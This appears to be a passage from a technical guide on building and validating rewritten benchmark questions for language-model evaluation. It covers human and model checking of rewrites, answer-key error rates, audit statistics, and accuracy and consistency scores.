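The Sosa pair shows how much the results of the two tests can differ, because listings differ on the date of *Misa Criolla* and on how to count *Cantora*.

| *Misa Criolla* | *Cantora* | True answer to q | True answer to q' | Answers that are certainly errors |
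|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | One album | 3 | 2 | 3 to q', and 2 to q |
| 1999 | Two albums | 3 | 3 | 2 to q |
| 1999 | One album | 2 | 2 | 3 to q' |
| 2000 | Two albums | 4 | 3 | 2 to q |

An agent that answers q with 2 is wrong in three of the four cases, including one where the answer key for q is also wrong. A system that answers q' with 3 is wrong in only two. So this pair is safer for planting than for asking q' directly, although the planted pages would be false in two of the three cases where the agent is wrong.

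Some of these checks follow from others. If b is the only correct answer to q' and a differs from b, then a must be wrong for q'. Checking a separately is still useful because we can sometimes show that a is wrong while b remains uncertain. Logic can also sometimes narrow the possible answers without a lookup. For example, the years 2001 to 2009 lie inside 2000 to 2009, so the answer to q' can't be larger than the answer to q. The two answers could still be equal, and ruling that out requires checking the discography.

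### Human checkers

The most demanding check is to give q' to someone who has not seen the proposed answer b, so that b can't influence them, and compare their answer with b. If several solvers disagree, the question may be ambiguous. This check is slow for questions that require searching.

Most researchers instead show people the rewrite with its answer and ask whether it is valid. Geva and colleagues qualified five crowdworkers and gave them feedback after every batch. Three workers judged each rewrite, and the majority vote decided whether it was valid. The table gives the share of rewrites they approved for each type, leaving out types with fewer than 40 checked rewrites.

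| Edit | DROP | HotpotQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a yes/no step | 97.2% | 98% | 98% |
| Replace the yes/no test | – | 97.6% | – |
| Flip the comparison | 90.2% | 88.5% | – |
| Remove a step | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| Replace the arithmetic | 79.6% | – | – |
| Change the last step | 55.1% | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| All checked rewrites | 85% | 89% | 90.3% |

The bottom row describes the rewrites that people checked, a sample that deliberately included many of the rarer types. Weighting each type by its real frequency raises the validity rate (the share of rewrites that are sound) from 85% to about 96%, because appended yes/no steps make up most of the full DROP set. Both rates are a poor guide for an evaluator who wants to change the last step, because almost half of those DROP rewrites were faulty.

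The median check took 31 seconds. At that pace, three votes on each of 1,000 rewrites would take about 26 hours, which is within the 17 to 50 hours that Gardner and colleagues' experts needed to write 1,000 edits. Generating rewrites automatically therefore saves less labour than it seems to if each one needs three human votes. These workers were also given a passage, and checking a question that requires a web search would take much longer.

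### Agreement among models

Models can check far more rewrites than people can, but several models may make the same mistake. The six reading models in Paranjape and colleagues' filter were copies of one model, trained from different random starting points. In hand-checked samples of 100, about 30% of the examples were faulty before filtering and 25% after.

The filter discarded only about 5% of the examples, which was too few. Even if all of those had been faulty, removing them would have lowered the fault rate only to about 26%. Fluency didn't help identify faulty examples either, since 96 of 100 sampled questions were fluent. For their own test of small changes, Paranjape and colleagues discarded incorrect examples by hand until they had 1,000 pairs for each of two kinds of edit.

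Requiring different models to agree unanimously is stricter. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the information is defective, using edited versions of answerable questions and their passages. Several models wrote edits, every model checked every edit against seven criteria, and a single objection rejected it. The checkers often disagreed, with agreement as low as 0.061 on kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A single expert then examined 180 of the unanimously approved edits from each of two benchmarks and passed 93.1% and 88.3%, judging roughly one in ten faulty.

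### A model that returns separate verdicts

Zhang and colleagues have a model check each draft, and they describe its task in two ways. In one description it returns three yes/no fields: whether b is supported as the answer to q', whether a would still naturally answer q', and whether q' is unambiguous. In the other it makes a single decision, with a one-sentence reason, after considering five points:

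- whether q' is unambiguous
- whether q' stays close to the topic of q
- whether b is correct for q'
- whether b is wrong for q
- whether the edit changes a real constraint and not just wording or formatting.

The three fields don't cover whether b is wrong for q, and the five points don't directly cover whether a is wrong for q'. An evaluator should ask for both judgments. Separate fields are also more useful than a single decision, because they show which test a faulty rewrite can still be used for and what the writing model needs to repair.

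Models seem fairly good at judging whether an edit preserves the original answer. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how much small changes to a prompt affect models, people judged whether an edit had removed or changed something the original answer depended on. They agreed with each other 89.2% of the time, and a model's judgments matched theirs 94.0% of the time. However, these figures are weak evidence that the model would catch a rewrite that was supposed to change the answer but didn't, because the edits were meant to preserve the answer and the model found only five failures among 2,400 edits.

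An evaluator who edits the passage instead of the question also needs to check that the old value is gone from the text, because a leftover mention would still support the original answer, a. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, makes this check after replacing a value in the supporting passages, and also requires that a faithful answer would change. The study excluded 25 records that failed validation from its main results.

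### When one model writes, checks and judges

In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 wrote and verified the rewrites and also judged the agents' final answers. If it has wrongly learned that someone's brother is called Peter, it can write "Peter" as b and then approve it, even when the verification call uses a new prompt.

The judging stage is less exposed to this kind of error because the judge receives a and b and only has to decide whether the agent's answer matches either. Three of the study's authors reviewed 48 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. The risk is greater when the evaluator asks q' and the system under test comes from the same model family. If that system repeats the error about Peter, its wrong answer counts as correct, while a system that gives the brother's real name is marked wrong.

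A model may also favour its own work for reasons unrelated to facts. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' benchmarks, models approved 91.0% of their own edits on average and 82.1% of other models' edits. The bias reached 25.8 percentage points for one model but was reversed for Claude 4 Sonnet, which approved 75.7% of its own edits, while other models approved 97.3% of them.

Using two model families is a sensible precaution, but the evidence doesn't show it is always necessary. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used GPT-4o to remove superficial cues from texts while keeping their classification, and Qwen3-32B, a model from another company, to check the edits. They chose Qwen3-32B after comparing six models on 1,350 examples where people often disagree, and it matched the human majority on 80.3% of them. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right label.

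In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used one model, Qwen2.5-32B, both to reword mathematics problems and to check the reworded versions. They chose the checker by its precision, which here means the share of accepted items that people also accepted. Qwen2.5-32B scored 98.00% and GPT-4o mini 90.67%. A later audit confirmed 117 of 120 accepted items. Precision is the right measure for this checker because accepting a bad rewrite puts an error in the answer key, while a good rewrite that is rejected only has to be replaced with another draft.

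The single-model arrangement therefore did at least as well as the mixed one, though on a different task. Both studies checked edits that were supposed to leave the answer unchanged. Checking such an edit mostly means comparing two texts, and the correct answer is already on record. Confirming b for an answer-changing rewrite requires a new fact, and the check can miss an error if both models hold the same false belief about that fact. A source the checker can read, such as the page with the staff numbers, is probably a better safeguard than a second model answering from memory.

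### What an audit of 40 can show

Zhang and colleagues had three annotators audit each of 40 accepted rewrites, ten from each of their four benchmarks. The annotators found that b was wrong for q in all 40, but confirmed that b was correct for q' in only 34.

The study calls the first result "answer-changing", but the annotators did not separately check whether a was wrong for q'. That is adequate for the study's test, in which agents answer q and the error of interest is b. Zhang and colleagues point out that all 40 rewrites help show whether agents transfer an answer from one question to another, while the 34 are the best evidence that true information can mislead them. Anyone asking the rewritten questions directly would first have to check that a is wrong for them, at least for the other six.

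On whether b was correct, the study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.771. This version of kappa handles more than two annotators, and its formula is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement that chance would produce. Three annotators form three pairs. If all three agree on a rewrite, its agreement is 1. If they split two to one, only one pair agrees, so it is 1/3. The annotators were unanimous on 37 rewrites and split on 3, so

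P_o = (37 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) / 40 = 0.95.

The published figures fit only one pattern of votes. All three annotators confirmed 34 rewrites, all three rejected 3, and the remaining 3 got one vote in favour and two against. That makes 105 yes votes out of 120, or 87.5%. Two votes drawn at random in those proportions would agree with probability

P_e = 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.78125.

Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.78125) / (1 − 0.78125) = 0.771. It is well below the raw agreement of 95% because annotators who say yes most of the time will often agree by chance. Geva and colleagues' workers reached a similar kappa of 0.71. A high kappa means the annotators were consistent, but they can still all be wrong, for example if they consult the same mistaken web page.

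A sample of 40 also gives only a rough estimate of the share of rewrites that are sound. For 34 sound rewrites out of 40, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works reasonably well in small samples, runs from about 71% to 93%, so as many as three in ten of all the rewrites could have an incorrect or unsupported b. Finding no faults in the sample wouldn't show that every rewrite is sound. If 91.2% of all the rewrites were sound, a random sample of 40 would contain no faults 2.5% of the time, so 40 out of 40 gives an exact lower bound of about 91%.

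| Rewrites audited | 95% interval if 85% pass | Lower bound if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71–93% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 77–91% | 96.4% |
| 200 | 79–89% | 98.2% |
| 400 | 81–88% | 99.1% |

To show that no more than 5% of rewrites are faulty, an evaluator needs to check 72 and find no faults. These calculations require a random sample of the accepted rewrites, and they apply to the set as a whole. Ten faultless rewrites from one benchmark would give a lower bound of only 69% on the share of that benchmark's rewrites that are valid. Validity can range from 55% to 97% depending on the type of edit, so an evaluator who plans to report results by type should audit each type separately.

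Auditing a sample of the rewrites gives an estimate of how many are faulty, but it leaves the faulty ones outside the sample in the test set. For a test set of a few hundred rewrites, it is better to check every one.

### An acceptance checklist

1. Have someone answer q' without seeing b, and record the source. Confirm b only if the two answers match.
2. Look for a second reasonable reading of q', such as another way of counting or another date for the same event. If it gives a different answer, reword the question or reject it. Long riddles built from clues need the most care here.
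3. Check whether a could be a correct answer to q' under any reasonable reading. If it could, don't treat a as an error when asking q'.
4. Check whether b could be a correct answer to q, including as a more or less precise version of a. If it could, don't use the rewrite for planting.
5. Name the one detail that changed. Reject the rewrite if the change is only in wording, or if several details changed at once.
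6. Record "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each condition. If b is unsure but a is certainly wrong for q', the rewrite can still show that a system repeated the old answer, but it can't show that a system answered correctly. If b is certainly wrong for q but unsure for q', an agent that adopts b has still erred, but the evaluator can't describe the planted pages as true.
7. If a model does the checking, use a different family from the writer and, where possible, from the system under test. Give it a source to read.
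8. Have people who did not write the rewrites check all of them, or a random sample of those accepted. Publish the number checked, the number that met each condition, and the interval.

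## Telling a system's error from an error in the answer key

When a system's answer differs from the recorded one, either the system or the answer key may be wrong. Checking the rewrites reduces the share of bad ones but rarely eliminates them, and evaluators usually trust the benchmark's original answers without checking them. Errors in the recorded answers to original or rewritten questions, called label noise, can make a robust system look fragile, so an evaluator needs to know how much label noise to expect.

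### How often the key is wrong

The most direct way to measure an error rate is to check every question in a random sample. *SALUS* (2026) did this for BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Reviewers found errors in 68 of 200 tasks, or 34%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 41%. The benchmark's maintainers changed only 21 of those 68 tasks in their own November 2025 update, so a corrected release can still contain many errors.

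BIRD's tasks are more complex than most factual questions. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-annotated 5,700 questions and estimated an error rate of 6.49%. But 57% of the virology questions had errors, so an evaluator who draws questions from one subject can't assume the average applies.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used a less laborious method on samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand only if at least one model disagreed with the answer key. About 5% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was faulty. This label noise had hidden some real model failures, because leading models scored about 95% and many people had attributed the remaining failures to noise.

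Vendrow and colleagues corrected the answers to 16 of 750 questions from the reading benchmarks SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, but removed 193 questions as badly written. Many of those were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. The true number of faults may be higher, because this method misses any question on which every model's answer matches a wrong answer key.

Newer and harder benchmarks do not necessarily have fewer errors. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, answer and worked solution. They also compared the recorded answers with repeated attempts by several models, and in-house experts made the final decisions. The team certified 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain.

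Some of the repairs affected only the worked solution, which isn't scored, so 1,143 overstates the number of errors that affect scores. The models' scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the whole benchmark. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the other two.

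An automated audit produced a similar figure. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major problems in 25.7% of them. It flagged 137 of 500 tasks (27%) from HLE but only 5 of 198 from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, so a hard benchmark can have few errors in its answer key. People who reviewed 56 of the major flags judged 73% of them fully right and 91% at least partly right. A flag doesn't always mean the answer is wrong, since 69% of the issues in science benchmarks lay in how the question was posed.

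Error rates are less well known for search-agent benchmarks. OpenAI removed 21 of the 1,287 questions in BrowseComp before release because their answers were wrong or ambiguous, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*. *FineVerify* (2026) later found 10 errors in 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version that uses a fixed collection of documents. People reviewed only the questions that a model had flagged, so the true error rate in that sample is at least 5%. Users on Hugging Face have reported several answers as wrong in GAIA, the source of the Sosa question, but these reports aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

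### What bad rewrites do to accuracy

Suppose an evaluator asks a system the rewritten questions and marks the answers against the recorded b. Let v be the validity rate of the rewrites and p the system's accuracy on the valid ones. Let r be how often the system's answer matches the recorded b when the rewrite is invalid. Then

observed accuracy = v·p + (1 − v)·r.

If v = 0.85, p = 0.90 and r = 0, the observed accuracy is 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%. The system has lost 13.5 points through no fault of its own. In general,

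false loss = p − observed accuracy = (1 − v)(p − r).

The false loss grows with p, so noise lowers a good system's score more than a poor one's. With the same rewrites and r = 0, a system with p = 0.50 loses only 7.5 points.

Bad rewrites can also create false evidence of overstability, the failure the evaluator is looking for. If an edit was supposed to change the original answer a but didn't, a system that still answers a is correct, but it is marked wrong and looks overstable because it kept the old answer.

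In practice r is rarely zero, because a system may make the same mistake as the person or model that wrote the key, or may guess what a vague question was meant to ask. In Zhai and colleagues' results, r ranged from 8% to 20%, the share of the time that models had matched the original key on questions whose wording or answer the team later changed. With r = 0.14, the observed accuracy in the example rises to 78.6% and the false loss shrinks to 11.4 points.

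Those results also show that r can differ a lot between systems. Before the repairs, Gemini 3 Pro matched the key on 19.0% of the changed questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7.9%. Afterwards, they scored 48.9% and 47.5%. The faults had therefore widened the gap between them from about 1.5 points to about 11. This pattern could arise if one model had seen the faulty key in training or was better at guessing what the question writer intended.

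An evaluator who knows v and r can solve the equation for p:

p = (observed accuracy − (1 − v)·r) / v.

The result is only as reliable as the estimate of v. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of 40 rewrites, for example, v could be anywhere from 71% to 93%. With an observed accuracy of 76.5% and r = 0, p is 82% if v is 93%. If v is 71%, the formula gives 108%, which is impossible, so the audit can't rule out a perfect system. The bad rewrites therefore still need to be removed, even when the score is corrected by formula.

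### Why consistency suffers more

Because consistency requires every answer in a contrast set to be right, one bad rewrite can make a system fail the whole set. Suppose each original has k rewrites, the errors are independent, and r = 0. A perfect system then passes only v^k of the sets. With v = 0.85, it passes 61% of sets with three rewrites and 44% with five. If the original keys are also wrong 5% of the time, these rates fall to 58% and 42%.

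Errors in the answer key also lower an imperfect system's measured consistency more than its measured accuracy. Take a system with p = 0.90 whose own errors are independent. If errors in the key lower its measured accuracy by 13.5 points, to 76.5%, its measured consistency over three rewrites falls by 28 points, from 73% (0.90³) to 45% (0.765³).

Errors may not be independent, since one obscure original can lead to several bad rewrites. If all the bad rewrites belong to the same originals, 85% of the sets are clean however large k is. If they are spread over as many sets as possible, only 55% of the sets are clean with three rewrites per set, and 25% with five. An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by auditing whole sets and counting the share with no errors. That share is the highest score a perfect system can get when r = 0.

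### A test with validated rewrites

Geva and colleagues scored each system on the original questions, on rewrites that people had approved, and on unchecked rewrites with the same mix of edit types, so their results can be used to check how much noise matters in practice. Matching the mix is important because some edits are harder than others. READER, a system trained on HotpotQA, scored 54.5 on the matched unchecked rewrites but 49.9 on the full unchecked set. Its score on the full set was 8.2 points lower than on the approved rewrites, but noise accounts for only 3.6 of those points.

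The table gives F1 scores. TASE is a system specialised for number-heavy reading questions, with one version trained on DROP and another on IIRC. The UnifiedQA row shows the version trained further on IIRC.

| System and benchmark | Original questions | Unchecked rewrites | Approved rewrites | Apparent loss | Part due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READER, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 54.5 | 58.1 | 27.7 | 3.6 (13%) |
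| TASE, DROP | 83.5 | 57.3 | 65.9 | 26.2 | 8.6 (33%) |
| TASE, IIRC | 69.9 | 41.2 | 45.0 | 28.7 | 3.8 (13%) |
| UnifiedQA, IIRC | 50.2 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 7.7 | 2.6 (34%) |

Most of the loss in every row is real. The IIRC figures are rough because scores varied by 2 to 5 points between training runs, about as much as the effect of noise.

These scores also give a rough value for r. People approved 89% of the HotpotQA rewrites they checked, so for READER, 54.5 = 0.89 × 58.1 + 0.11 × r, and r is about 25. On DROP, Geva and colleagues left the yes/no rewrites out of TASE's score, and people approved about 82% of the rest, which gives an r of about 18. Assuming r = 0 would have overstated the damage. r may be above zero partly because F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. People may also have rejected some clumsy questions whose recorded answer was right.

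The estimated share due to noise could be too high or too low. Some faulty rewrites probably survived the majority vote, which would make the estimate too low. People may also have rejected some sound questions because they were difficult, which would make the approved set easier than the unchecked one and the estimate too high.

Validation reversed the result for one type of edit, in which Geva and colleagues changed the last step of a question. The specialised systems seemed to do worse on the unchecked rewrites than on the originals, but they did better on the approved rewrites, both on DROP and on HotpotQA. People had rejected 45% of the DROP rewrites of this type, so if r were 0, a perfect system would have scored only about 55 on the unchecked ones. The gain on DROP is weak evidence that the edit made questions easier, because it rests on just 38 approved rewrites. But an evaluator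 who relied on the unchecked rewrites would have reported a weakness that the approved ones don't support.

Geva and colleagues conclude that unchecked rewrites are good enough for measuring robustness. That was reasonable when systems were losing more than 20 points, but it's a poor guide for a stronger system with a smaller loss. If p = 0.95 and v = 0.95, noise alone can lower the score by 4.75 points, which might be the entire difference between scores on the original and rewritten questions.

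### When the original key is wrong

Errors in the original key have different effects in the two kinds of test. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent the same original questions twice, once under normal conditions and once with nearby evidence added, and marks both runs against the same key. Let w be the share of questions for which the recorded a is correct. Let p₁ and p₂ be the agent's accuracy on those questions without and with the added evidence, and let r₁ and r₂ be how often it matches a wrong key. The observed drop is

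w(p₁ − p₂) + (1 − w)(r₁ − r₂).

If the agent matches the wrong answers equally often in both runs, r₁ − r₂ is zero and the wrong keys add nothing to the measured drop. The measured drop is still smaller than the real one, because only the correctly keyed questions can show a real drop. With w = 0.95, a real drop of 10 points appears as 9.5.

A change in how often the agent matches the wrong keys doesn't cancel. Suppose w = 0.90 and the agent has memorised some of the wrong answers. It matches the wrong key 30% of the time without added evidence, but only 10% of the time with the added pages, because they lead it to look more closely. This adds 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 points, to the observed drop, even though the agent has become more accurate on those questions. An evaluator who doesn't know r₁ and r₂ can say only that this term lies between −(1 − w) and 1 − w, or within 10 points either way in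 this example.

Comparing the answers to q with the answers to q' cancels even less of the error in the keys, because the two questions have separate keys. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 90% on both, and r = 0 for both. If 95% of the original keys and 85% of the rewrites' keys are valid, it scores 85.5% on the originals and 76.5% on the rewrites. The 9-point difference comes entirely from the rewrites having more invalid keys. A single mistake can also make both keys wrong when a program computes b from a, as some of Geva and colleagues' rules do.

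The rewrite-answer adoption rate avoids much of this problem. It counts how often the system answers q with b, so it never compares the system's answer with a. If someone has verified that b is wrong for q, a system that answers q with b has made an error, whatever the right answer is. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, b was wrong for q in all 40 rewrites. Likewise, a system that answers q' with a has made an error if someone has verified that a is wrong for q'.

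The original key matters again when the evaluator splits the adoption rate by whether the agent answered correctly without the added pages, as Zhang and colleagues do. If the key's answer a is wrong, a question that the agent first answered correctly is put in the incorrect group. The evaluator also can't judge an answer that is neither a nor b without trusting a or checking the question again.

### Disagreement without an outside key

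One way to avoid answer keys is to have a model write a question with a known answer and then solve it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models this way. In one test, the model received a multiple-choice question it had already answered correctly. It had to edit the question so that every existing option became wrong and a new option, "None of the above", became right. For example, it could change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" while keeping the options 8, 9, 10 and 11. It then had to solve the edited question.

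The models often failed to choose "None of the above". Agreement averaged 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the result expected from guessing among five options and 1 is perfect. Since guessing succeeds a fifth of the time, the models chose it on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40, or 52%, of the questions on average. GPT-5.2 chose it on about 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 77%.

A miss could mean that the model wrote a sound question and then solved it wrongly, or that one of the old options was still correct and the model found it. Here v is the share of edits that really made "None of the above" correct, and p is the model's accuracy on those edits. If r = 0, we know only that v·p = 0.52, and several very different models fit that result.

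| Sound edits (v) | Accuracy on sound edits (p) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 52% |
| 72% | 72% | 52% |
| 52% | 100% | 52% |

One of these models edits perfectly but solves badly, and another does the reverse. An outside check of the edited questions would have told them apart. Mancoridis and Hitzig audited 200 outputs from across their tests, but they had the auditing model check only whether each output followed the format instructions, not whether its content was correct. That was enough for their purpose of measuring whether models are self-consistent, but it doesn't show how many of the misses were errors in solving.

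Agreement doesn't establish that an answer is right either. In a medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in a set of clinical cases. This pattern held across models, but within a single model, agreement on a topic didn't predict mistakes on that topic.

One expert may not be able to tell whether the system or the answer key is wrong. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a study in which unassisted experts checked claims from long research reports. They were right on only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. Checking a single claim could require reading several long documents.

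### Sorting failures by hand

If the goal of the review is to find errors in the key quickly, the evaluator can start with answers that the system gave confidently and the grader rejected. GPT-5.2 was often confident when the key was at fault. On the HLE questions whose wording or answer later changed, its calibration error (the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy) fell from 63 before the repairs to 28 after them.

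Reviewing only confident failures can't show how common errors in the answer key are. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, is based on such a review, and it states that the overall error rate remains unmeasured. Estimating the rate requires a random sample that includes answers the grader accepted. Reviewing only failures can also raise a system's score but never lower it, because it misses cases where the system's wrong answer matched a wrong key.

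For each item under review, the following order puts the cheap checks before the expensive ones.

1. Read the exact prompt that the system received. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) found that none of its formatting edits to two multiple-choice benchmarks had changed the prompt that the scoring program built. If the same thing happened to an answer-changing rewrite, the system would see q twice and look completely overstable. When testing planted evidence, check that the pages appeared in the agent's search results.
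2. Compare the system's final answer with the key by eye. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark that marked "$5.00" and "5 dollars" wrong because the recorded answer was "$5".
3. Ask whether the question has one definite answer. Wang and colleagues' auditor imagines giving only the prompt to five experienced people in the field, and asks whether most of them could produce an answer that the grader would accept. A question that people understand but find hard passes this test, so difficulty doesn't count as a fault.
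4. Have someone solve the question from sources, as when checking a rewrite, without telling them which answer came from the key and which from the system. For a question with many clues, they should check each clue separately, because an answer can fit most of them and still fail one.
5. Look for a second answer that also satisfies every condition. *FineVerify* found such questions by having a model check all its candidate answers, even after one had passed.
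6. Assign one of the verdicts below, and have another person repeat the work on a sample.

| What the reviewer finds | How to count the answer | What to do with the question |
|---|---|---|
| The edit or the planted page never reached the system | No result | Fix the test and run it again |
| The grader rejected an equivalent answer | Correct | Fix the grader |
| Several answers are defensible | No result | Reword or remove it |
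| The key is wrong and the system is right | Correct | Correct the key |
| The key and the system are both wrong | Error | Correct the key |
| The key is right and the system is wrong | Error | Keep it |
| The sources don't settle the answer | Unresolved | Keep it, and report the score both ways |

Reviewers need an "unresolved" verdict because without it they will tend to side with either the key or the system. Zhai and colleagues left 689 HLE questions unresolved. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* has about 95 questions on which a capable system disagreed with the key and the reviewers couldn't prove the key wrong.

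Suppose a system answers 100 rewritten questions and the grader accepts 76. The reviewer examines the 24 failures and finds 9 real errors, 6 wrong keys where the system was right, 2 grading mistakes, 3 questions with several defensible answers and 4 unresolved cases. Removing the 3 ambiguous questions leaves 97. The system was right on at least 76 + 6 + 2 = 84 of them, and on 88 if it was right in all 4 unresolved cases. Its accuracy is therefore between 86.6% and 90.7%, provided the 76 accepted answers are correct. The reviewer should also check a random sample of those.

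Any change to the answer key should apply to every system in the comparison. If the evaluator corrects the key only for questions that one system failed, without rescoring the others, that system gets an unfair advantage. When the answer to an original question is corrected, the evaluator should also recheck the rewrites made from that question, since their answers may have depended on it.

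## Asking the rewritten question and scoring the answers

Once the rewrites and their answers have passed the checks, the evaluator can ask a system the original and rewritten questions under the same conditions and score the two answers together.

### Running a pair

The two questions need separate sessions. In a shared session, the system's input for q' includes its own answer to q, which can help or mislead it. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a similar setup in *MATH-Perturb*. They showed models a competition mathematics problem and its solution, then asked a rewritten version that the old method couldn't solve. With the example, o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model, solved 24 rewrites that it had failed without it and failed 24 that it had solved, so its overall score didn't change. Some of these reversals were probably ordinary variation between runs, but Huang and colleagues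 attribute others to models following the old solution too closely.

The instructions, tools and length limits should also be the same for both questions. Huang and colleagues didn't let models run code, because brute-force search solves many of their problems without mathematical insight.

It is worth asking each question several times because answers vary between runs. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same rewrite 20 times, it answered correctly half the time, so a single run could have recorded a right or a wrong answer.

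The evaluator then sorts each answer to q' into one of four groups: the new answer b (2 in the Sosa example), the old answer a (3), any other answer, or no answer. Refusals and replies of "I don't know" count as no answer. If the network fails, the evaluator should run the question again, because the failure is not evidence about the system. It also helps to decide in advance how to treat a reply that offers two answers. Counting it as wrong is reasonable if the instructions ask for one.

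Answers are easiest to sort when the questions are multiple-choice. In one of their tests, Mancoridis and Hitzig have the model edit a question so that the option next to the old answer becomes correct. The options stay the same, so they include both the old answer a and the new answer b. But a system that guesses at random among four options will, on average, pick a in a third of its errors, so the evaluator has to allow for chance before calling those answers overstable.

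### Four scores

Suppose each original has one rewrite. Let p be the share of originals the system answers correctly, p' the share of rewrites it answers with b, and c the share of pairs in which it does both.

- Accuracy on rewrites is p'. It treats the rewrites as an ordinary test set.
- Accuracy after a correct original is c/p. It leaves out pairs in which the system couldn't answer even the original, perhaps because it lacked the facts.
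- Consistency, with only one rewrite in each contrast set, is c.
- The repetition rate is the share of pairs with a correct original in which the system answers q' with a. It measures overstability directly.

*Logic-RL* (2025), a study of training models on logic puzzles, offers a precedent for the second score. It defines a "consistency ratio", the share of the problems a model originally solved that it still solves after a small change. The paper multiplies accuracy on the originals by one minus this ratio to get a memorisation score. If p is accuracy on the originals and c is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, the score is p × (1 − c/p) = p − c. This is the share of pairs in which the model gets the original right and the changed version wrong, which can result from careless reading as well as memorisation.

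Some of the correct original answers used to select pairs are lucky. A system with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would, on a second run, get only about half of the originals it first answered correctly right again, even without any edits. To account for this, the evaluator can ask q again in a new session and compare c/p with the share of correctly answered originals that the system gets right again.

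Luck also affects consistency. With several runs, the evaluator can multiply the system's success rates on q and q' for each pair, then average the products over all pairs. A system that answers each question correctly half the time gets 25% for that pair.

### Equal accuracy, different consistency

Consider two systems that answer the same 100 pairs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions right | 68 | 52 |
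| Only q right | 12 | 28 |
| Only q' right | 2 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 2 |
| Accuracy on originals | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on rewrites | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy after a correct original | 85% | 65% |
| Consistency | 68% | 52% |
| Repetition rate | 4 of 80 (5%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

Neither accuracy score distinguishes A from B, but their errors are distributed differently across the pairs. Most of A's errors are in pairs where it gets both questions wrong, which suggests that it lacks some knowledge but that its answers usually reflect the edit. B nearly always gets at least one question right, but often misses the other. A system that ignored the edited detail would show this pattern, because it would give the same answer to both questions and be right on only one.

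For these accuracies, consistency could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. It can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies, and it can't be less than p + p' − 1, because the system makes 20 + 30 errors on 100 pairs, so at most 50 pairs can contain an error.

Real systems with the same accuracy can also differ in consistency. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) tested classifiers on comments in a mix of Hindi and English. In many of their pairs, one comment uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns the same slur. Two simple classifiers were both 76.7% accurate, but one labelled both comments correctly in 62.6% of pairs and the other in 52.8%. Part of the gap may come from 90 unpaired comments that count towards accuracy but not consistency.

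Consistency scores are comparable only between systems tested on the same contrast sets, because larger sets are harder to pass and errors in the answer key lower even a perfect system's score.

### Reading systems in 2020

Gardner and colleagues reported these scores for five reading and question-answering benchmarks. DROP tests arithmetic, and Quoref tests understanding of what expressions refer to. ROPES requires applying a cause and effect described in a passage to a new situation. BoolQ has yes/no questions, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how often something happens. Some edits change the passage rather than the question.

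| Benchmark | Original test | Edited items | Consistency | Edited items per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 4.8 |
| MC-TACO | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

The first two score columns show F1 for DROP and Quoref, and the percentage of correct answers for the other benchmarks. The systems were small by current standards and trained for each benchmark, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

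If the ROPES system's successes on the original and edited items had been unrelated, it would have passed about 0.477 × 0.325 = 15.5% of the sets. It passed 17.6%, so getting the original right was hardly any guide to whether it would get the edited version right, assuming that the 47.7% accuracy also holds for the originals in the contrast sets.

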